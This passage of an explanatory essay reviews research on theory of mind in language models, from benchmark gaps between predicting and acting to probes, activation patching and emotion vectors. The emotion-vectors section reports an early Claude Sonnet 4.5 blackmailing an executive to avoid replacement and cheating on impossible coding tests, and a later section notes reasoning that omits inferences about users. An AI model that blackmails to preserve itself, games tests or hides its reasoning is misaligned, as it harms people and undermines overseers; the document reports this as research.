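Gu and colleagues also tried reminding models of their earlier answers. They first asked a model whether Mary knew about the mould, then included its answer in the prompt for the next question. With this reminder, GPT-4o's accuracy on behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. On judgment, Claude reached 84.1%, but GPT-4o reached only 42.2% and Llama-3.1-405B 25.8%.

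Saxena and colleagues combined the reminder with what they call test-time training, a brief form of training done during the test. Before each test question, the model practised on one behaviour question from the same kind of scenario, with the correct answer supplied. This practice took three small training steps and changed only a few numbers added to the model, which the researchers reset before the next question.

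| Model and question | No help | Reminder | Reminder and training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, behaviour | 28.9% | 63.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judgment | 26.2% | 34.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, behaviour | 50.7% | 62.0% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judgment | 74.0% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-oss-20B, behaviour | 69.6% | 74.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-oss-20B, judgment | 3.1% | 17.6% | 18.7% |

Most of Llama's improvement on behaviour came from the reminder, as training without it raised accuracy only to 37.1%. On judgment, Llama stayed well below chance regardless of the help it received. Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on judgment than on behaviour, so a single figure for applied accuracy would hide large differences between the two questions.

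The size of the gap also depends on how researchers obtain a model's answer. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on knowledge without help, with a gap of 72 points. In Gu and colleagues' tests, nominally the same model scored 88.1% on knowledge, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgment, a gap of about 42 points. Gu and colleagues had the model write its answer, while Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the two options, which may explain some of the difference.

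#### Missing ability or unused ability

Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from "Mary doesn't know" to "Mary will pay", or it may have that reasoning but not use it unless something prompts it to.

The effect of the reminder seems to favour the second explanation, since the reminder contains only the model's own answer. But the reminder also identifies the relevant fact, and the model may be unable to do that itself. Similarly, a student who can finish a proof once the teacher has written the first line may have known that line and not thought of it, or may not be able to work out how to start a proof.

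Results from worked examples are even harder to interpret. When Saxena and colleagues put the solved behaviour question in Llama's prompt instead of training on it, accuracy on behaviour rose to 66.0%, but accuracy on judgment fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had taught the model to account for Mary's ignorance, accuracy should have risen on both questions, or at least not fallen on either. Llama may simply have followed the example in choosing the ordinary action, which is always the correct answer to the behaviour question in this test.

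Failure to improve isn't conclusive either, because another kind of help might have worked. With the reminder alone, GPT-4o still scored below chance on judgment, but it scored 94.7% when Gu and colleagues added the instruction "Think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of".

On a harder test, even correct descriptions of the mental states helped little. DynToM follows characters through five scenes and includes questions about how their mental states change. In one case, a hotel employee suspects some guests, learns that they were on a scavenger hunt, and later suspects a colleague of theft. Saxena and colleagues gave three small models a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for each scene. Overall accuracy rose from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss-20B. Guessing would score about 14%. (These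 averages appear to include some questions asked without the table.) So these models can be given a correct account of a character's mental states and still answer questions about the character incorrectly.

### The same theory in two worlds

Theory-theorists think people have a theory of how minds cause behaviour. If so, people should be able to use it to predict actions from mental states and infer mental states from actions, even in unfamiliar settings. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested the model for three properties that such a theory would have: coherence, abstractness and consistency. They didn't require the theory to be the same as people's.

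In their first world, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o reads what Jason believes is in each container, which fruit he likes and what each really holds, and then predicts which he will open. The researchers tested all 243 combinations.

The second world is a foreign film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture of the two. The early film corresponds to the box and the late one to the basket, so every situation in one world has a counterpart in the other.

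#### Coherence and abstractness

A coherent theory combines beliefs, desires and effort systematically. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of a simple program that does this, and with versions of the program that ignored one or more of the three. GPT-4o's predictions matched the full program's best in both worlds, which is some evidence of coherence. The test isn't very demanding, though, because the nearby box is the right answer 85% of the time in the first world.

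To test abstractness, they checked whether GPT-4o's answers in one world predicted its answers in the other.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
| --- | --- |
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What the character believes | 0.78 |
| What the character likes | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and likes together | 0.39 |

A model with one abstract theory should score close to 1. GPT-4o came fairly close for beliefs, but its inferences about what someone likes hardly carried over. This fits uneven results elsewhere, such as o3's much lower score on desires than on beliefs in ToMBench.

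However, a careful person might give somewhat different answers in the two worlds, especially about what the character likes. Someone who dislikes oranges can take just an apple from a box that holds both fruits, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of an action romance, and might sensibly wait for the later film. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is also stronger evidence of a person's tastes than walking 50 steps.

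#### Consistency

The third test compares the model's predictions with its explanations. Suppose Jason thinks the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges, and he walks to the basket.

| What Jason might like | Model's probability that he walks to the basket | What it should then infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only oranges | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only apples | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, assuming the three possibilities are equally likely beforehand. If the model is asked directly what Jason likes and gives "both" a probability of 0.6, its explanation of his walk contradicts its predictions.

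Muchovej and colleagues also used a more forgiving test that leaves out the probabilities. They fed the mental state that GPT-4o had inferred back into the prediction question and checked whether it then predicted the action that the character had taken. "Jason likes both" would fail, because if Jason liked both, he would have opened the nearby box. An inference can pass without being true, as long as GPT-4o predicts the character's action from it.

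GPT-4o fell short on both tests in both worlds. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions are unrelated to its inferences, but a failure to reach near-perfect agreement doesn't establish that. They did show that someone who reads GPT-4o's explanation of why Jason walked across the room can't rely on GPT-4o to predict a next move that fits the explanation.

Muchovej and colleagues tested only one model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. They expect other models to behave similarly, but that is a guess, and reasoning models might well do better. They also expected a system with a theory of mind to score at or near the maximum, but they report no human results for either world, so it is unclear whether people would pass. People attribute their own tastes to others and give rough answers when asked for probabilities, but they would probably still be more consistent than GPT-4o was.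 The study doesn't show by how much.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

A model can also use what it infers about someone to choose what to do next, which is closer to what a dialogue system has to do. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) calls the ability to predict another's behaviour "literal theory of mind" and the ability to adapt to it "functional theory of mind". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a mismatch between the two a "knowing-doing gap".

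Riemer and colleagues measure adaptation by regret, the reward a player misses by not playing as well as possible:

regret = Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

*r*\*ₜ is the reward that the best response to this partner would earn in round *t*, and *r*ₜ is the reward the model earned. In the simplest experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who noticed the pattern would win almost every round, while random play would give a regret of about 1 per round.

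Llama-2 70B Chat predicted the opponent's move correctly 92.1% of the time. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been about 0.12 per round, but its actual regret was 0.86, not much better than random play. A simple program that learned its moves by trial and error had a regret of 0.08.

These models date from 2023, and the opponent hardly had any mental states to infer. A text predictor should also be good at continuing the series "rock, rock, rock". By contrast, GPT-5 adjusted its play to its opponents in Sohail and colleagues' version of the game. The older result is still a clear example of a correct prediction that had almost no effect on what the model did.

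#### Ask, tell or pass

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested newer models with a game in which the right move depends on what other players know. The model and its teammate B play against C and D. They watch people put objects in containers, move them, and leave the room. The model can then ask someone, tell someone, or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point. Then one player has to say what is in a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point.

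Suppose C puts an orange in the bag, then B leaves, then C leaves, and B will later have to say what is in the bag. B saw the orange go in, so the model should say nothing. If someone had swapped the orange for a banana after B left, the model should tell B about the swap.

Ackerman tested 28 models. Without reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent models matched people on the tasks about other players. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all the tasks. The ten human players did well throughout, though Ackerman recruited them from online groups on AI alignment and doesn't treat them as typical.

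Ackerman ran two further versions of the task on some of the more capable models without reasoning, to find out where such models went wrong. In one, the models got a list of who knew or believed what in place of the story. In the other, they got the story but answered a question about someone's knowledge or belief instead of choosing a move.

| What the model had to work out | Move, from the story | Move, from the list | Answer to a question |
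| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether B knows | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Whether B's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Whether the model itself knows | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |

Part of the large apparent gap in the second row between naming a belief and acting on it comes from the scoring. Ackerman scored the question about B's belief only on stories where the belief was false, but many of the wrong moves came in stories where it was true. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 told B about the orange that B had just seen, but when it used reasoning, it worked out that B already knew, and passed. Models often told people things needlessly, which may come more from a habit of being helpful than from a mistake about what B believed.

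The list of mental states helped these capable models a great deal, so they could choose a good move once they had the states in a convenient form. Their main difficulty was keeping track of the states without writing anything down. The list did little for the seven weakest models still available. Their average on true and false beliefs rose only from 42.9% to 50.2%, about what guessing would give, so they had trouble choosing the right move even when given the states.

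In the last row of the table, the model has left the room and should recognise that someone may have moved the object, then ask its teammate. No model did this reliably without reasoning. This matters for conversation too, because a chatbot that doesn't account for what it has no information about in Hanna's case has no reason to ask her.

### Choosing what a speaker says next

Ackerman's game covers only knowledge and belief. The speaker profiles in *DialToM* cover more, and come from real conversations in counselling, emotional support and charity fundraising. In one task, models read part of a conversation and pick the best description of a speaker's state. In the other, they see only a profile and choose one of four continuations. Guessing would score 25% on both tasks. The ranges cover the three kinds of conversation.

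| Model | Naming the state | Choosing the continuation | Choosing, with easy wrong options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% | 62–95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% | 68–95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97–99% | 10–12% | 62–93% |

The easy wrong options came from unrelated conversations, so a model could often rule them out by topic. The hard ones closely resembled the right continuation. GPT-5 scored below chance on these, which means it regularly chose particular wrong options.

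The task is solvable, since a professional counsellor got all 20 sample questions right. A second expert, who had helped to write the paper, got 80%, as did Gemini 3 Pro on the same questions. But 20 questions is a small sample, and the researchers had already dropped nearly half of the continuation questions after checking how far human reviewers agreed on the answers.

The naming scores also need to be read with caution. Ordinary participants scored only 24% to 32% on that task, close to guessing. People are probably better than that at recognising feelings in a conversation, and the researchers suggest that the participants' concentration wavered. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions that served as answers, so other models may have found its style easy to recognise.

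Gemini 3 Pro is the exception, and the researchers tried to show that its skill was real by replacing the descriptions with contradictory ones, which made "none of the above" the right answer. Gemini 3 Pro chose it 80% to 95% of the time. But a model can also pass this check by tending to reject every description. Mistral 24B, which had scored only 5% to 8% on the original questions, chose "none of the above" at least 97% of the time.

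They also gave Mistral 24B the written reasoning from Gemini 3 Pro, which raised its score on the counselling questions from 6% to 60%. GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. The researchers take this as a sign that Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can teach a weaker model how to use mental states. They had hidden the references to answer options, but the text still included arguments against the wrong ones. Mistral may therefore have inferred Gemini 3 Pro's choice and copied it. Copying GPT-5's answers would have raised its score very little, because they were usually wrong.

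The task also demands more than most conversations do, because the model sees no dialogue. A chatbot would have Hanna's messages as well as its own description of her. The models in *DialToM* did better as the researchers restored the conversation, but this doesn't show whether they used the description or just followed the topic.

### From a correct reading to a reply that fits

Suppose the model helping Joel correctly writes, "Hanna does not know about the budget cut," but then drafts a message to her that includes, "As you know, the cut left us no choice." The draft treats something the writer knows as something Hanna knows, which is the same mistake as predicting that Mary will report the mould.

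This can happen because the model ignored its own sentence, which is a failure of faithfulness, or because it used the sentence but drew the wrong conclusion, for example that a passing mention of the cut would be enough to inform her. Editing the sentence and checking whether the draft changes would reveal the first problem but could miss the second, because the draft could change with the sentence even when the model draws the wrong conclusion from it.

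Having a model write down its reading of the other speaker before it replies should help, as the reminders did on SimpleToM. But even with its own answer about the mental state in the prompt, GPT-4o got about one in six behaviour questions wrong, and those questions only required choosing between two actions, which is much easier than writing to a colleague. Similarly, a correct hypothesis from ToMAgent about its partner is useful only if the reply takes it into account, and the scores for whole conversations don't show how often that happens.

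A developer could measure this with pairs of cases, one in which someone has told Hanna about the cut and one in which nobody has. People would first check whether the model's statement about her knowledge is right, then whether the draft fits it. Suppose the statement is right in 95 of 100 cases and the draft fits in 60 of those 95. Reporting only the 95% accuracy would be true but misleading, because the draft fit just 63% of the correct statements. Using both kinds of case would also catch a model that always explains everything, which would do well if the test only included cases where Hanna hadn't been told.

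Joel can make a simpler check before he sends the draft. He can read it without the explanation, list what it assumes Hanna knows and wants, and compare that list with what the model wrote about her.

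## What is represented inside the model

Joel's check compares two pieces of text. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for an interpretation of Hanna that doesn't appear in the model's output, and test whether it affects the reply.

### Reading a state and changing it

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from these numbers. To build one for resentment, a researcher would collect messages from resentful and contented people, record the activations as a model processes them, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new messages, the activations contain information that separates the groups.

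*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Probes of the models' activations could recover both what the character believed and what the reader knew to be true, so the activations represented the two separately.

A probe can score well without showing that the model represents a speaker's emotion. Activations are computed from the text and retain much of its content, so a probe for resentment might just detect the word "awful". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing a probe's score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input can achieve without the model's activations, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows.

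share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe scores 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.65. If the floor is 0.10, the probe has recovered 91% of what the model could have worked out beyond the simple features, but if the floor is 0.55, it has recovered half. Garg also revisited four influential studies that used probes on language models, including one on user demographics. Some of the studies' claims held up against a floor computed from the input text, but the text alone largely explained other results they had claimed.

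Even a probe that scores far above the floor doesn't show that the model uses the information. Similarly, a car's fuel gauge lets the driver predict how far the car will go, but moving the needle doesn't change that distance. To find out what causes an answer, researchers intervene by changing some activations and seeing whether the output changes. They can copy activations from one text into the processing of another, or steer the model by adding a chosen pattern to its activations. A large enough change may alter the output whatever it represents, so as a control, researchers compare its effect with that of a random change of the same size.

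### Two lookups in a story about drinks

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used interventions to work out how models answer questions about characters' beliefs. They studied Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, all fine-tuned to follow instructions. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque jar with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

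According to Prakash and colleagues, the model gives each character, object and drink an internal marker for its place in the order.

| Marker | Character | Object | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Bob | Jar | Beer |
| Second | Carla | Cup | Coffee |

The model stores the markers for Carla and the cup alongside the word "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their markers to find the marker for the matching drink, "second". It then uses that marker to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these lookups a lookback, because a later token draws on information stored at an earlier one.

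The best evidence comes from an intervention on Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. The researchers wrote another story in which Carla and the cup come first and the cup holds tea. They copied the activations at the last token before the answer from this story into the model's run on the original story, one layer at a time.

| Where they copied the activations | Llama-3-70B's new answer | What the activations seem to hold |
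| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers 34 to 52 | Beer | The marker "first" |
| After layer 56 | Tea | The word "tea" |

"Beer" is the wrong answer in both stories. It makes sense only if the model received the marker "first" from the second story and used it to look up the first drink in the original. Prakash and colleagues saw this effect consistently when they copied layers 34 to 52. When they copied later layers, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 cases. They also located the earlier steps by swapping the markers stored with the two drinks, which changed the answer to the other drink and worked best in layers 33 to 38.

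#### What one character saw another do

Neither character knows what the other has done unless the story says so, and the prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" when a character doesn't know. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should know about the coffee. The researchers found that the model forms another marker at the sentence about who can see whom, then uses it at later tokens to retrieve information about the person observed.

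To test this, they took a story in which Bob could not see Carla and copied in activations from one in which he could. Replacing only the activations for the sentence about visibility in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink. Replacing only those for the question and the tokens after it worked after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither replacement worked alone, but making both did. This fits a lookup that needs two matching copies of a marker, because altering one copy would leave them mismatched. The results suggest that the lookup retrieves the marker of the person observed, but stories with only two characters can't settle this.

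These experiments used only questions that the models had answered correctly, so they explain successes and say little about failures.

### Belief tracking or general bookkeeping

Carla fills the cup herself, so her belief about what is in it is true. A model could answer just as well by looking up the cup's contents, without considering her. Even in the stories about visibility, characters may not know what a cup contains, but they never hold a false belief about it. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, which does include false beliefs, but most of their detailed evidence is about matching people and objects with drinks, a skill a model would also need to remember which customer ordered what.

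In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models from three families (Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2) statements in which belief and reality conflict, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found two separable parts.

The first part, called a slot, holds a colour. The component of the activations found to control the answer about Anna's belief could also change the answer about reality, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect. The slot therefore seems to hold any colour, whether it is what somebody believes or what is real.

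The second part, a router, acts when the model processes the question and selects which colour the model reports. Steele and colleagues copied in the router's activations from a different text about somebody's belief. A model that would have reported the cup's real colour then reported the colour Anna believed it to be. This happened every time, and the model never gave the colour from the other text. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2 cut its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 95.6% to zero, while removing random components of the same size had almost no effect.

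The study also shows how a probe can mislead. In one model, a probe at the colour word classified perfectly whether the word came from the statement about belief or the one about reality. But the component that controlled the answer at that word did not distinguish between the two. Someone using only the probe could easily have concluded that the model separates belief from reality there.

The router may not be specific to minds. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the companion paper by Steele and colleagues, compared beliefs with paintings, films, the past and hypothetical situations. A component trained to control one kind of context also controlled the others, with 71% to 89% of its usual effect, and beliefs were not especially separate from the rest. The models in this study had only about three billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In the first paper,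 models of this size could not reliably work out a belief from what someone had seen. The companion study avoided this difficulty by stating each belief outright.

An undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Sahin compared how Qwen2.5-14B handles beliefs and photographs. When Joel moves the demo phone, a photograph of it in its drawer becomes out of date, much as Hanna's belief does, but a photograph has no mind. Sahin found that the same attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens, mattered in both cases.

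Some evidence points the other way. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that researches how models work. The system tested Pythia-1B, a small model, on facts that conflict with somebody's belief. For example, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, but it is in New Jersey.

| Intervention | Accuracy about James's belief | Accuracy about the fact |
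| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86% | 78% |
| Switch off one head | 34% | 71% |
| Switch off three other heads | 100% | 21% |

These heads have different functions, but they may not be specific to beliefs. The first might copy a city from the prompt and the others might recall one from training, which would produce the same results. Replacing James with an out-of-date newspaper would help test this.

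Overall, I think the evidence favours general bookkeeping, which can still be part of genuine inference. In Steele and colleagues' first study, changing which of two painters a character had seen changed a Qwen model's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. The answer therefore depended on evidence about what she knew, as genuine inference requires. People may also use general abilities to keep track of beliefs, so using the same mechanism for beliefs and photographs would not by itself distinguish models from people. None of these experiments explains how a model attributes resentment to someone who says "Fine, do it your way".

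### Whose emotion a model represents

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling that emotion, without naming it. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is an emotion vector, a pattern of activations that they could look for when the model processed other texts or add to the model's activations.

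The vectors respond to meaning as well as to individual words. When a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol for pain, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was 8,000 mg than if it was 1,000 mg. Although the vector was active during the user's message, it reflected the danger of the situation, so a developer would be wrong to treat it as a measure of the user's feelings.

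#### The speaker and the other speaker

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different tone, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless, to separate the user's emotion from the model's planned response. The vectors at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to those just before the reply, with a correlation of 0.11. The vectors just before the reply also better predicted its emotional tone (0.87 compared with 0.59). The "loving" vector rose before every reply, whatever the user had expressed.

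The researchers then used dialogues in which they had set each speaker's emotion separately. They found one set of patterns for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly unrelated set for the other speaker's emotion. The same patterns appeared when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore distinguishes the two speakers' emotions by who is speaking at the time, not by a permanent label for the user or for its own character.

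If Hanna were chatting with the model, her resentment should therefore appear in the "other speaker" patterns while the model writes its reply. But those patterns also seem to include how the present speaker might react, so a strong signal could partly reflect the reply the model is preparing as well as Hanna's resentment.

The researchers also looked for a lasting record of what a character feels, whether or not the character shows it. They trained a probe to choose among 15 emotions, and it was right 76% of the time for characters who were hiding theirs, compared with about 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, though, the probe responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that it had learned quirks of its training dialogues, and they found no convincing evidence of a persistent emotional state. The model may instead use earlier text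 to infer a character's emotion each time it is relevant.

#### What steering changed

In one test, the model plays a company's email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Adding some of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, while subtracting that vector or adding the "calm" vector lowered the rate to zero.

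Steering also changed how the model treated users. One user wrote that their paintings predicted the future and that they were now scared to paint disasters. Claude normally pushed back politely. In response to the same message, it called the paintings a gift with more of the "loving" vector and was blunter than usual with less. These vectors came from stories and resemble the "present speaker" patterns more than the "other speaker" ones, so the results are better evidence of how the model behaves than of how it interprets the user.

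In another experiment, the model had to write code that would pass impossible tests. It cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered against "desperate" and about 70% of the time when strongly steered towards it. In the example described, the model's text showed no clear sign of desperation. An internal state can therefore affect what a model does without appearing in its written reasoning.

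#### Representing an emotion and having one

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that these internal patterns cause it to behave somewhat as a person with the emotion would. They do not claim that it feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that even this goes too far. In their view, the functions of emotions are to help a person interpret a situation and to reorganise how the person responds to it.

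They find partial support for the first function, since the model detects the emotional significance of a conversation. But they point out that studies of the human brain have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion, and that the same emotion looks different in different people and situations. A stable "fear" vector therefore seems to them more like knowledge of what fear is than like fear.

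On the second function, they say fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and that these changes last for a while. They see no such reorganisation in Claude, where the vectors affect the output much as other features of the text do. Evidence of sustained changes in attention, processing speed and how the system responds would persuade them. They don't require a body, because they think a group of people can have a collective emotion.

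This is a reasonable standard, but I don't think they show that Claude fails it. They argue that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, but what a model attends to still varies with the text. An emotion vector could therefore shift the model's attention, and an experiment could test whether it does. The demand for lasting changes is also disputable. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may be the wrong thing to look for in a system that can consult any earlier part of the conversation.

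The disagreement matters much less when a model is interpreting another person. It is enough for the model to know what resentment is and to recognise that Hanna probably feels it.

### Comparing the stated reading with the internal one

A model's written explanation of a user may differ from what its activations represent. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu compared the two in games with hidden information, using versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. They asked each model about something it could not see, such as an opponent's card, and trained probes to predict the same thing from its activations just before it chose a move.

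The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was guessing a secret word, for which the researchers had to use a different kind of probe. They also tested how much a similar program could predict from the information in the prompt alone, the kind of baseline Garg recommends. This program was nearly as accurate as the probe at estimating how often an opponent made each move. On some harder questions it did little better than chance, so the activations contained more than a copy of the prompt.

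The researchers trained the probes on the correct answers, so the probes found the most accurate information available in the activations, which may differ from what the models relied on. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the models knew the answer and chose not to give it. Steering the internal reading only weakly affected the models' moves. Writing the reading into the prompt affected them more, but neither reliably improved results. Choosing the best move for the probes' reading would have earned more in about 95% of games. A model's stated reading can thus be less accurate than its internal one, while the model makes poor use of both.

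#### A model's picture of its user

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what models infer about their users. They asked three small models multiple-choice questions about 13 user attributes, such as education and intentions. They then trained a program to compress each model's activations into 128 numbers and insert them into a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation. They adjusted the program until the second copy gave the same answers about the user as the first.

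In Llama-3.1-8B, edits to this compressed representation aimed at one attribute changed the model's answer about that attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for similar edits to the ordinary activations and 13% for random changes. The edits were not very precise, because answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time. Changing the user's apparent intentions also affected whether the model refused the same harmful request.

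This method shows that a model's representation of its user can affect its behavior. It is less suited to finding an interpretation that the model would not report, because the training target was the model's own answers about the user. The attributes were also demographic or safety-related, and did not include passing feelings such as Hanna's.

Probes can also fail when they are trained on prompts that state an attribute or strongly hint at it, as some earlier probes were. When Holmov and colleagues recreated such a probe for Llama, it scored 0.99 out of 1 on prompts of that kind but 0.43 on natural conversations. A probe for resentment trained on "I resent this decision" might likewise fail on "Fine, do it your way".

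A model's written reasoning can leave out its inferences about a user. Holmov and colleagues cite a study in which leading models changed their behaviour according to the user's inferred identity but rarely mentioned it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test with a simulated assistant that could infer a user's beliefs from emails, messages and browsing. The models sometimes adopted a preference from these sources without mentioning it in their reasoning.

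Asking the model about its own internal state may not help either. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers added patterns for pain, sadness or fear to models with seven or eight billion parameters, asked the models about the change, and compared their answers with those they gave from the text alone. In 106 of 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength, adding the pattern never helped a model name the emotion when the text alone had not. The experiment tested reports of the model's own state, not its reading of a user, and larger models may do better.

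#### A check for Hanna's case

Suppose Hanna talks to the model directly, and it writes that she is resentful. A researcher could read the model's internal "other speaker" patterns, alter them, and see whether the reply changes.

| Written reading | Internal reading | Does altering the internal reading change the reply? | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resentful | Resentful | Yes | The model is using the reading it states |
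| Resentful | Content | Yes | The model is using a different reading from the one it states |
| Resentful | Resentful | No | The reply depends on something else, such as a habit of apologising |

Probing and altering the model's internal patterns could reveal a reading that the model never wrote down. Editing the written explanation could miss such a reading, because it only shows whether the text affects the reply. The researcher should record the internal reading before the model writes its explanation, because writing the word "resentful" would activate the concept of resentment whatever the model had inferred. Altering the patterns by the same amount in a random direction would show whether the reply changes for some unrelated reason. The researcher would also need messages in which people in different moods use the same words, so that the probe can't succeed just by recognising the phrase.

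Joel can't do any of this through a chat window, because it requires access to the model's activations. Researchers have that access for openly available models, but for other models usually only the developer does.
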